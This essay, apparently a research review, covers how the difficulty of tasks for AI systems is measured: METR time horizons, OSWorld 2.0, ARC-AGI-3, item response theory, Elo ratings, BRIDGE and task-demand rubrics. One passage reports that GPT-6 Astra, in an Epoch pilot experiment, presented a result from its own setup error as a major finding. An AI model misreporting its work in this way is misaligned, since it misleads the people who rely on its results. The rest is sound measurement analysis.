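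The same line crosses 50% at about 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, more than 40 times as long, so the gap that METR found in 2025 remained a year later. This calculation treats every task as having the median length and ignores other differences between the two versions. OSWorld 2.0 deliberately includes situations that its designers thought earlier benchmarks neglected, such as messages that arrive partway through a task and change what the user wants.

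Within the benchmark, people's difficulty ratings only loosely predicted how hard agents found the tasks, and nearly half of the tasks rated easy were still hard for agents. Agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final check, and rarely because they could not click a button or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. A person who notices an error halfway through a long form can correct it, but a solver that rarely does so is closer to Ord's model, in which a single mistake fails the whole task.

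Partial scores hide this problem. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points but completed only a fifth of the tasks. Agents completed almost none of the longest tasks, even though their partial scores stayed high. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task. This is probably a partial score, since GPT-5.5 completed only about 13% of the tasks. If so, GPT-6 Astra completed fewer than 72.6% of them.

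### Games that people could solve and AI systems could not

ARC-AGI-3 is a sharper example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments, like small computer games, and the solver has to figure out how they work. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading AI systems scored under 1%. A month earlier, Opus 4.6 had reached its 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, and these games take a person far less than 12 hours. Ranking the games and METR's software tasks together by human time would have wrongly predicted that AI systems would do well on the games.

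The gap closed within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model used moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Although the tasks and the people had not changed, human time was a poor guide to how hard AI systems found these tasks in March and a reasonable one by November.

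The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows how much the setup matters, since the model, the games and the time a person would need were the same in both tests. Anyone predicting an AI system's success from human time has to specify which tools the system is used with, because they can change its success rate as much as a new model can.

### Work that needs judgement

Most of the evidence that human time predicts difficulty for AI systems comes from tasks that a computer can grade. AI companies can train systems on these tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction or judging an argument. If that training explains much of AI systems' progress, two tasks that take people the same time could differ greatly in difficulty for AI systems, depending on how easily the answers can be checked.

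Kinniment and colleagues tested some of this work in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks cannot establish a trend, and staff judgments of usefulness may be less consistent than a program's check of an answer. But public models had by then reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, so length alone is unlikely to explain these failures.

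Epoch AI found a similar contrast in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by Epoch's standards for staff. The two best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

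In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models under test. It was evidently able to write the code for such an experiment but not to recognise that the result made no sense. Fable 5.1, shown many examples of Epoch's style, still put too much into a graphic, while a designer produced a simple chart from the same instructions.

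A system that scores 65% is not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, because the standards it meets may be the easier ones. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one attempt and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer systems in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six systems met the standard for employees, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities.

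Human time appears to be an even weaker predictor across a wider range of jobs. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of workers' evaluations and found that human time predicted AI success poorly across many kinds of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian add that a single scale of difficulty may still be useful for such work, even if human time is a poor way to label it.

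In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's horizons with data that AI companies published about their own research. He calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's figures reflect the speed of staff who know the code, adjusting for that difference alone could reduce the factor of 33 to between about two and seven. Naam's estimates of METR horizons are also indirect, because he starts from extrapolations that convert scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons.

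If the gap were constant, METR's trend would still be useful, since a forecaster could divide every horizon by the same number. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But four months is a short period for comparing growth rates, and staff may give AI systems harder problems as the systems improve, which would make the measured horizon rise more slowly than the systems' ability.

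## Difficulty estimated from patterns of success and failure

A record of which solvers succeeded at which tasks is enough to estimate how hard each task is, without timing anyone. Item response theory (IRT) does this by finding the solver abilities and task difficulties that make the record most probable.

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed the simplest version while studying children's reading. He recalls in *On Specific Objectivity* that the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs asked in 1951 how the reading ability of 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had developed. The pupils had taken harder tests as they improved, so nobody could compare their early and later error counts. Rasch therefore had about 500 schoolchildren read two or three of the test texts each. Their errors on neighbouring texts were roughly proportional, so a child who made twice as many errors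 as a classmate on one text made about twice as many on the next. Rasch could then model the expected number of errors as the child's weakness multiplied by the text's difficulty.

Rasch modeled right and wrong answers in a similar way, by setting the odds of success equal to the solver's ability multiplied by the task's easiness. Taking logarithms gives the formula log-odds = ability − difficulty.

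### Fitting a small table

Suppose four AI systems attempt three tasks, with these results:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System W | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| System X | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
| System Y | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| System Z | pass | fail | pass | 2 |
| Systems that passed | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

A program can start by setting every ability and difficulty to zero. Every attempt then has a 50% chance of success, and the chance of getting this table is 1 in 4,096. The program then adjusts the numbers until no further change makes the table more probable. This method is called maximum likelihood. It gives abilities of −0.9 for W and X and 0.9 for Y and Z, and difficulties of −1.3, 0 and 1.3. With these values, the chance of getting this table is about 1 in 620.

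With these numbers, W has a 60% chance of passing task 1, a 29% chance of passing task 2 and a 10% chance of passing task 3. These add up to about one expected pass, and W passed one task. The fitted Rasch model always matches the total number of passes for each solver and each task. It gives W and X the same ability even though X passed a harder task, because its ability estimates depend only on how many tasks each solver passed.

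Twelve results are far too few for reliable estimates, and with so few tasks this method also exaggerates the gaps between them. A better method removes ability from the calculation. To compare tasks A and B, take only the solvers that passed exactly one of them. For any such solver,

chance that it passed A / chance that it passed B = e^(difficulty of B − difficulty of A)

The solver's ability appears in the odds for both tasks and cancels out of their ratio, so we don't need to know it. If 30 of these solvers passed A and 10 passed B, the ratio is 3, so B is about 1.1 units harder. Extending this method to all three tasks in the table gives difficulties of about −0.8, 0 and 0.8.

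Rasch explained this cancellation to the economist Ragnar Frisch in 1959, and Frisch's surprise made Rasch see how much it mattered. Without the cancellation, a comparison of two people could depend on who else took the test. Rasch likened this to letting the heights of books on a shelf affect whether a bottle holds more than a glass.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted success rates. Analysts therefore can't determine the zero point from data and must set it by convention, for example by making the average difficulty zero. We need to know the convention to interpret a difficulty of 2, but not to interpret a gap of 2 between two tasks.

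### Tasks whose success rates rise at different speeds

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success rise equally fast with ability on every task. The two-parameter model gives each task its own rate, called its discrimination:

log-odds = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

A task's difficulty is still the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of success. In this model, if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination, the predictions stay the same, so the size of a unit is a convention too.

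Suppose task A has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1, and task B has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0. A solver of ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time on A and 50% on B. A solver of ability 3 succeeds 98% of the time on A but 82% on B. So A is harder for the weaker solver, and B is harder for the stronger one. The two tasks are equally hard for a solver of ability 1.33, who succeeds 66% of the time on each.

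The order of difficulty also depends on how reliable we want the solver to be. A 50% success rate takes more ability on A (1) than on B (0), but a 90% success rate takes more on B (4.4) than on A (2.1). B is therefore the harder task for anyone who needs reliable work.

The Rasch model produces one ordering of tasks for all solvers by assuming that the tasks have equal discrimination, so their curves have the same shape and never cross. If the discriminations actually differ, the curves cross and no single ordering, including the model's, is right for all solvers.

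Discrimination can differ a lot between benchmarks. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to AI results on several benchmarks. METR's tasks had a discrimination of 3.92, while GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, had 1.10. At those values, a system needs about 0.6 more units of ability to raise its chance of success from 50% to 90% on a METR task, but 2.0 more on a GDPval task.

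Unequal discriminations also affect the solvers' scores. Jo and Wilson note that two AI systems with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different questions. In the two-parameter model, a pass on task A counts four times as much as a pass on task B, because A's discrimination is four times as high.

Testers disagree about what to do when the Rasch model fits badly. Some switch to the two-parameter model, which describes the data better. Others keep the Rasch model and remove or rewrite the tasks that don't fit. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* justifies the stricter approach on the grounds that calibrating a test should give the same results whoever takes it. Removing tasks is risky for anyone forecasting AI progress, however, because the tasks that fit badly may be an important part of real work.

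Both models normally assume that a stronger solver is at least as likely to succeed on every task. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Benchmarks Reliable* by ranking six language models by their average score on a benchmark and asking each model every question 20 times. They flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance could easily explain. On GPQA, the difficult science questions, they flagged 48% to 58% of the questions, depending on which six models they used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% with six models from one family, which false alarms alone could explain, since the test allowed up to 5%. With a mix of models from different developers, they flagged 28%.

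Some of the flagged questions had faulty content or scoring. But GSM8K had the same faults whichever models were tested, so those faults don't easily explain the rise from 4% to 28%. It seems more likely that the same questions tend to be hard for models from one family, with less overlap between families.

### When difficulties carry over to other solvers

If the model is right, a task has the same difficulty whether weak or strong solvers attempt it, a property called parameter invariance. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, illustrates this with two groups who answer the same question, one with abilities from −3 to −1 and the other with abilities from 1 to 3. Solvers with an ability of −2 succeed about 11% of the time and those with an ability of 2 about 95%, so the question looks hard in the first group and easy in the second. But a curve fitted to either group gives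 the same difficulty, −0.39, and the same discrimination, 1.27, because the two groups' results lie on different parts of the same curve.

Baker's two groups give the same difficulty estimate because the example assumes that their answers follow the same curve. With real solvers, invariance requires that one main ability explains the results, the results are independent once we know ability and difficulty, and the curve has the right shape.

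The interpreter and the mechanic don't meet the requirement of one main ability, since each is good at what the other is bad at. Baker warns that difficulties estimated in one group do not carry over to a second group if a question measures a different ability in the second group, or if the test is unsuitable for that group.

Independence here means that, for a solver of known ability, passing one task doesn't change the chance of passing another. *BRIDGE* violates independence by counting each machine learning competition in MLE-bench as three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median score and winning a medal. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of making a valid submission and a 30% chance of winning a medal. If the results were independent, it would win a medal without a valid submission 6% of the time, which is impossible. Treating linked results as independent makes the estimates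 look more certain than they are.

AI systems make systematic errors when a question's wording changes, and these errors also break this rule. Jo and Wilson add that sampling settings and the surrounding conversation have similar effects. Repeating an attempt doesn't solve the problem, and Nguyen and Fithian treat repeated runs by one system on one task as partly redundant.

To check the shape of the curve, testers can sort solvers into groups of similar ability and compare each group's success rate with the prediction. A standard measure of misfit is

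sum over groups of: number of solvers × (observed rate − predicted rate)² / (predicted rate × (1 − predicted rate))

A large total means a poor fit. If only a few tasks fit poorly, the cause may be erratic results, but Baker suggests that many poor fits are a reason to doubt the model.

Difficulties fitted on language models may not hold for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use language models in place of human test-takers. The models often rank questions by difficulty much as people do, but the level of agreement varies widely between subjects and tests. On a national achievement test in Brazil with 1,031 questions, ten language models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were. Models also tend to have similar abilities, which makes difficulties estimated from their answers unreliable, especially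 for easy questions that nearly all of them answer correctly.

A change of language is a milder test, because the solvers remain the same kind of system. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) used difficulties estimated in one language to select questions, then checked how well that selection worked in another. For a set of arithmetic problems, the median rank correlation was about 0.95 or higher. For MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, difficulties from the simpler one-parameter model carried over better, with a median correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.80 for the two-parameter model. Using discrimination as well as difficulty lowered the correlation to 0.78.

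Later AI designs could also change the order of difficulty. An agent that watches continuous video might easily close the moving pop-up windows that screenshot-based agents fail to close, while tasks that depend on long reasoning might remain as hard as before. A single increase in ability would not describe that change.

### Tasks that nobody has solved

A task's difficulty can't be estimated reliably if every solver fails it. Suppose 20 systems of ability 0 each attempt a task once and all of them fail. In the Rasch model, the chance of this is 38% if the difficulty is 3, 87% if it is 5 and 99.9% if it is 10. Higher difficulties always fit better, but beyond about 5 the improvement is too small to matter.

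The failures set a lower limit on the task's difficulty. If it were below about 1.8, the chance of all 20 systems failing would be less than 5%, so we can be fairly confident that the difficulty is higher. But the same limit applies to every task that all 20 systems failed, however hard it is.

Analysts can get a finite estimate by using a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the results, about how difficulties are distributed. If the same systems attempted two tasks and all of them failed both, the tasks then get the same difficulty estimate unless the prior includes other information about them. Liu and colleagues used priors in *BRIDGE* but still excluded the tasks that no model had solved in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because they considered those tasks' difficulty estimates too unreliable to convert into human completion times.

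A single success makes an estimate possible, though an uncertain one. If one of the 20 systems passes and the other 19 fail, the most probable difficulty is 2.9, at which each system has a 5% chance of passing. But a lucky guess or scoring error would have the same effect on the estimate as a real success.

### Rating tasks like chess players

The Elo formula for chess ratings is the Rasch model in different units. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, treat each attempt as a match between a solver and a test question, with a win for the solver if it succeeds. The solver's expected score is

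1 / (1 + 10^((task rating − solver rating) / 400))

Elo and IRT differ mainly in how they estimate ability and difficulty. IRT usually fits all the results together, while Elo updates both ratings after each match. For example, a model rated 1700 should beat a question rated 1500 about 76% of the time. If a match can move a rating by at most 32 points, the model gains 8 points for a success and the question loses 8. If the model fails, it loses 24 and the question gains 24. *AGI-Elo* uses a version of Elo that moves uncertain ratings further than well-established ones.

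Sun and colleagues rated questions and solvers on six datasets, ranging from image recognition to planning a car's route. Their ratings gave almost the same order as average scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 in absolute value for questions and 0.998 for solvers. They present this as evidence that the ratings are reliable, but when every solver attempts every question, the Rasch model ranks both solvers and questions by their total scores anyway. The ratings are therefore useful for showing how far apart questions are in difficulty and for predicting success rates, rather than for ranking.

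The predicted scores were fairly accurate. When Sun and colleagues grouped questions by rating, a solver's average score in a group differed from the prediction by an average of 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the dataset. However, they used the same matches that produced the ratings, which is an easier test than predicting new results.

*AGI-Elo* also measures how far AI systems are from mastering a dataset. The hardest MMLU question is rated 2446, 287 points above the best model's 2159, so that model's expected success rate on it is 16%. To reach 99%, a model would need a rating 1,085 points above the best model's. But if none of the models answered the question correctly, its rating is finite only because every question starts at 1500 and is matched against models a limited number of times. More failures would raise the rating, so the measured distance to mastery could grow even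 if neither the question nor the best model changed.

### Converting difficulty into human time

IRT difficulties have no natural unit. *BRIDGE*, which Liu and colleagues released in February 2026, gives them one by matching them to human times. Liu and colleagues combined AI results on METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, GDPval and Cybench, and fitted a single two-parameter model to all of them. They had results for 51% of the possible pairs of system and task. They then used METR's human times to fit a straight line:

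log of human time = slope × difficulty + constant

The fit had an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times the human time. A task three units harder than a one-hour task would take a person about 11.5 hours. Liu and colleagues can use this line to estimate a human time for a task that nobody has timed, as long as enough AI systems have attempted it and some have succeeded.

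Liu and colleagues tested the conversion on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted the tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The typical predicted time rose from each band to the next and matched the bands better than the alternatives did. Times calculated from raw success rates were too short. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also estimated the times from the task descriptions, but their estimates were too close together to separate the longer bands well.

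On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human time, but the R² was only 0.45. This is probably because either most of the tasks took people similar times or a few predictions were badly wrong. If the times were similar, guessing one typical time for every task might also have been within a factor of two for many of them. The recorded times also come from the first solvers in hacking contests, who are probably faster than METR's baseliners.

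Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. They assume that AI capability grows exponentially, so ability, which is on a logarithmic scale, rises by the same amount each year. The logarithm of METR's time horizons also rises by the same amount each year, because the horizons grow exponentially. Plotting ability against the logarithm of the horizon must therefore give a straight line, and difficulty is on the same scale as ability.

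This argument assumes exponential growth, so it cannot support a forecast of it. It is also about leading systems over time, so it is no reason to expect individual tasks to lie close to the line. The evidence for linearity therefore has to come from how well the line fits the data.

The R² of 0.81 comes from the same three collections as Kwa and colleagues' 0.83, and the wide range of task lengths raises both. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so difficulty is a poor guide to how long a task in that range takes. Many of *BRIDGE*'s predicted times for SWE-bench Verified fall in that range, with the most common between 4 and 15 minutes.

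Few AI systems connect METR's tasks to the other benchmarks. Only six had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, and only GPT-4o had results on both METR's tasks and Cybench. Liu and colleagues checked how missing data affects the estimates by deleting half of their results at random, and the order of the tasks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.97). But random deletion doesn't show what would happen if the few shared systems were unusually good or bad at METR's tasks.

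In *BRIDGE*, the length of task that the best available system has a 50% chance of completing, measured in human time, doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours in late 2025. Liu and colleagues describe this as independent support for METR's trend, and the pace is close to METR's original estimate of a doubling every 207 days. The support is only partly independent, because METR's human times set the scale and its tasks are part of the data, though the newer benchmarks supply all the results for the most recent systems.

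*BRIDGE* reduces the need to time people but still requires AI systems that can solve the tasks. To rate a task that every system fails, researchers have to use other evidence, such as features of the task.

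## Difficulty judged from the task before anyone attempts it

Teachers often judge how hard an exam question is by reading it. The same approach could rate tasks that every AI system fails, because it needs only the task's instructions, tools and success criteria. Researchers have used rubrics to rate what a task demands, trained statistical models to predict difficulty from a task's features, and priced tasks in dollars.

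### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question on 18 demands instead of giving it a single difficulty. Eleven of the demands are mental skills, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. Each demand has a rubric that describes levels from 0, for a task that does not need it, to 5 and above, with three example questions for each level.

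One question in the paper is a logic puzzle: if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E, what follows about A and E? (Nothing definite follows.) A language model reads the puzzle with the rubric for logical reasoning and picks the level that fits best, perhaps 4. It then reads the rubric for understanding other minds and gives the puzzle a 0, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The levels from all 18 rubrics make up the puzzle's demand profile. The puzzle also gets a number for how hard the answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%, because a random guess is wrong three times out of four.

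The volume demand covers tasks that are hard only because there is a lot to do. Ten easy additions marked as one question give a solver ten chances to make a mistake, but require no more arithmetic skill than one addition. The rubric makes volume proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task without interruptions. METR's whole measure of difficulty is therefore close to volume, which is just one of the 18 demands, except that METR times people where it can and Zhou and colleagues use a rater's estimate.

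The rater was OpenAI's GPT-4o. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. It then gave nearly 290,000 ratings to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

Judging by the ratings, many benchmarks do not measure what their designers intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable use of most of the other skills. Three tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty levels, so they reveal little about how a system's performance changes as such questions get harder.

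### From demands to abilities

A system's ability on one demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate ability in natural science, Zhou and colleagues keep only questions where no other demand has a higher level than natural science knowledge, so a failure is less likely to have another cause. They then plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that passed this filter, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower the model's average score to below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

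The calculation uses no other system's results, whereas in IRT adding new systems can shift every estimate. But the curve needs questions hard enough to make the system fail, and the best models in the study still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Zhou and colleagues complete each curve by adding an artificial point at level 20, where they assume success is zero, and they give that point half the total weight. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on this assumption.

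A system's ability profile can both predict a failure and explain it. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and a task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its other three abilities exceed what the task requires. Adding up the levels would hide this, since the system's total is 9 and the task's is 5.

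### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict its individual results. Each statistical model takes the 18 demand levels and the number for guessing as inputs and outputs a chance of success. The researchers scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

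Predictions based on the demand ratings had an average AUC of 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 for benchmarks left out entirely. The researchers also trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict success from the text of the question. It matched the demand ratings on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. This is probably because it learned to recognise particular benchmarks by their wording, whereas a demand rating such as level 4 in logical reasoning is supposed to mean the same thing in a law exam and a physics exam.

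Predictive accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for the reasoning models, which included the strongest systems in the study. Their AUC dropped by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours on a software project, because all the questions were text, few required the solver to act or adapt, and the strongest system tested was OpenAI's o1.

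### Tying the levels to people

A level 4 task in logical reasoning is not necessarily as demanding as a level 4 task in history. Zhou and colleagues designed the rubrics around a rule of thumb that a tenth as many people can succeed at each level as at the one before. Between 10% and 100% of the world's population should succeed at a task rated from 0 to 1, between 1% and 10% at a task rated from 1 to 2, and so on.

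Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace this rule with data. They collected questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the health study UK Biobank. The people who took these tests are not typical of humanity, so the researchers asked a language model to adjust each success rate. The model sees the question, the observed rate and a description of the people tested. It then estimates the rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for how much people forget after they leave school. The level is

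level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would succeed)

where B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. Suppose 20% of a group of 15-year-olds solve a problem, and the model estimates that 8% of all people would. With B = 10 the problem's level is 1.1, and with B = 3 it is 2.3.

Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each demand. If B were 3 for one demand and 10 for another, level 2 would mean one person in nine on the first scale and one in 100 on the second. Once the scales are comparable, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities. This fits everyday experience, because a fact that one person in 100,000 knows may be easy for a language model.

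The calibration suits volume less well. Volume starts as the logarithm of the time a person would need, and the formula converts it into the share of people who would succeed. But a task that takes a long time isn't necessarily one that few people can do. Most people who can write could copy out a telephone directory by hand, though it would take months.

To test the adjustments, Romero and colleagues gave the language model the success rates of one group of test-takers and asked it to predict those of the full sample. The best version made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. The estimates for the whole world are harder to check because nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity. They are least certain at the top levels. With B = 10, level 5 corresponds to one person in 100,000, so a few thousand test-takers would probably include nobody who could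 succeed at it.

### Learning which features matter

Researchers can also use past results to learn what makes a task hard, rather than have a rubric's designers decide in advance. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) first fit Rasch's model to AI agents' results on coding benchmarks. They then train a linear formula to predict each task's fitted difficulty from its features. Some features are embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent text. Another 15 are ratings by a language model, such as how easily someone can verify a solution and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. For a new task, the formula predicts a difficulty, which Rasch's model combines with an agent's known ability to estimate the agent's chance of success. Rating new tasks this way would save designers money, because running an agent through SWE-bench Verified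 typically costs $350 to $500.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on tasks that it had not seen, from benchmarks that it had. The AUC for each benchmark was:

| Benchmark | Same difficulty for every task | Difficulty predicted from features | Difficulty fitted to the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
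| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

A predictor that treats every task as equally hard still scores about 0.7, because it knows which agent made each attempt and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The features contribute only the improvement on that score. On SWE-bench Verified they closed just over half of the gap between the first and last columns, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 they closed less than a third. Zhou and colleagues avoided this high baseline by training a separate predictor for each system, in which case treating every question as equally hard gives an AUC of 0.5.

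Predictions were worse for a benchmark left out of training. A predictor trained on the other three benchmarks with the best set of features scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with more than 0.9 for difficulties fitted to the results. Ge and colleagues call these predictions coarse first estimates.

The formula also uses information that a forecaster may not have. The rater sees the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and a correct solution. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the problem statement alone gave an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.845 when the rater saw all four. On GSO, where the task is to make programs run faster, hiding only the solution lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728. Unsolved problems, which matter most to a forecaster, have no solution to show the rater, so predictions for them are likely to be less accurate.

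*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried to explain the exceptions to METR's trend and found that a language model's ratings of METR's tasks explained almost nothing that human time had left unexplained. This can be consistent with the positive results above, because the test was harder. Features that predict difficulty better than assuming every task is equally hard may still add nothing once we know how long each task takes a person.

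### Seventeen benchmarks without trial runs

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, August 2026) extended this work beyond coding to 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including mathematics, web browsing, hacking and office work. A rollout is an agent's full attempt at a task. The paper showed that AUC can be misleading across so many benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty scored 0.806, though neither method can distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

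Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well their predictions ordered the tasks within each benchmark, using a rank correlation that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The length of the task's description gave a correlation of only about 0.1. The best single type of feature was a measure of uncertainty. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about the task, then measured a much smaller model's uncertainty about what came next at each point in that text. Frequent or sudden uncertainty may indicate that a task is hard.

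This measure gave a correlation of 0.193 when the predictor had been trained on tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.137 on a benchmark left out of training. All the features together gave 0.399 and 0.225. In a variant of the test, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time if it had been trained on tasks from that benchmark and 60% if it had not, where chance would give 50%. Its performance varied widely between benchmarks left out of training, and on some it was probably no better than chance.

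The method uses about one twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run agents ten times on each task. However, it may not avoid trial runs entirely. Claude can reason for up to 4,000 tokens, which could amount to an attempt at solving a short mathematics problem.

A wrong prediction can be informative, because results also reflect faults in the tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that systems often failed, and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Krsteski and Meyer had predictions for two tasks that the audit discussed, and both looked about average in difficulty. Agents succeeded on one only 9% of the time, and the audit had found that its description left out necessary information. They succeeded on the other 72% of the time, and the audit had cited it as a task that models may have seen in training. Two cases are only an illustration, but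 they suggest that ratings are useful even where results exist, because a difficulty estimate fitted to results cannot distinguish a hard task from a broken one.

### Is a language model a neutral rater?

A language model that rates tasks is an AI system, so its own strengths and weaknesses could affect the ratings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model can predict whether a language model will solve a mathematics or coding problem from the language model's internal activity, recorded before it starts to answer. On problems that people had also attempted, this activity tracked how hard a problem was for the model, which differed from how hard it was for people. A model asked only "how hard is this?" might therefore rate how hard the task is for itself.

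Rubrics should reduce this risk because they focus the rater on the task's content and give examples of each level. The results of Zhou and colleagues allow a rough check, since GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 systems tested. The demand ratings predicted GPT-4o's successes better than any other system's, with an AUC of 0.88. This is probably not because GPT-4o's ratings were biased towards its own idea of difficulty, since the two comparison methods, which didn't use those ratings, also predicted GPT-4o's successes best.

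Researchers can keep the ratings stable by using the same rater and rubrics, so a task rated in 2026 keeps its levels when a better model appears. But an old model may misjudge tasks it cannot understand. If researchers switch to a newer rater, they have to rate the old tasks again to keep the scale consistent.

The learned predictors also depend on AI systems through their training data. Ge and colleagues, like Krsteski and Meyer, train their formulas to match difficulties fitted to agents' results, so those results determine the weight of each feature. Suppose agents in 2026 often fail tasks that involve reading a very large amount of code, and agents in 2028 handle such tasks easily. A formula trained in 2026 would overestimate how hard those tasks are for the 2028 agents, even if it described the tasks' content perfectly. Demand levels avoid this problem because they do not use any system's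 results. But combining 18 levels into a single order of difficulty requires weights, which have to come from some group of solvers, whether people or AI systems.

Forecasters would learn more if researchers rated the difficulty of a set of tasks that every current system fails, left the ratings unchanged, and recorded which tasks later systems solve first. Predicting the difficulty of new tasks in today's benchmarks is easier, because agents have already solved many similar ones.

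### What clients pay

A task's market price also exists before any AI system attempts it, and could measure difficulty if harder jobs paid more. In SWE-Lancer, whose freelance jobs come from the hiring site Upwork, prices hardly tracked difficulty, according to *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, an essay from the AI company Fulcrum.

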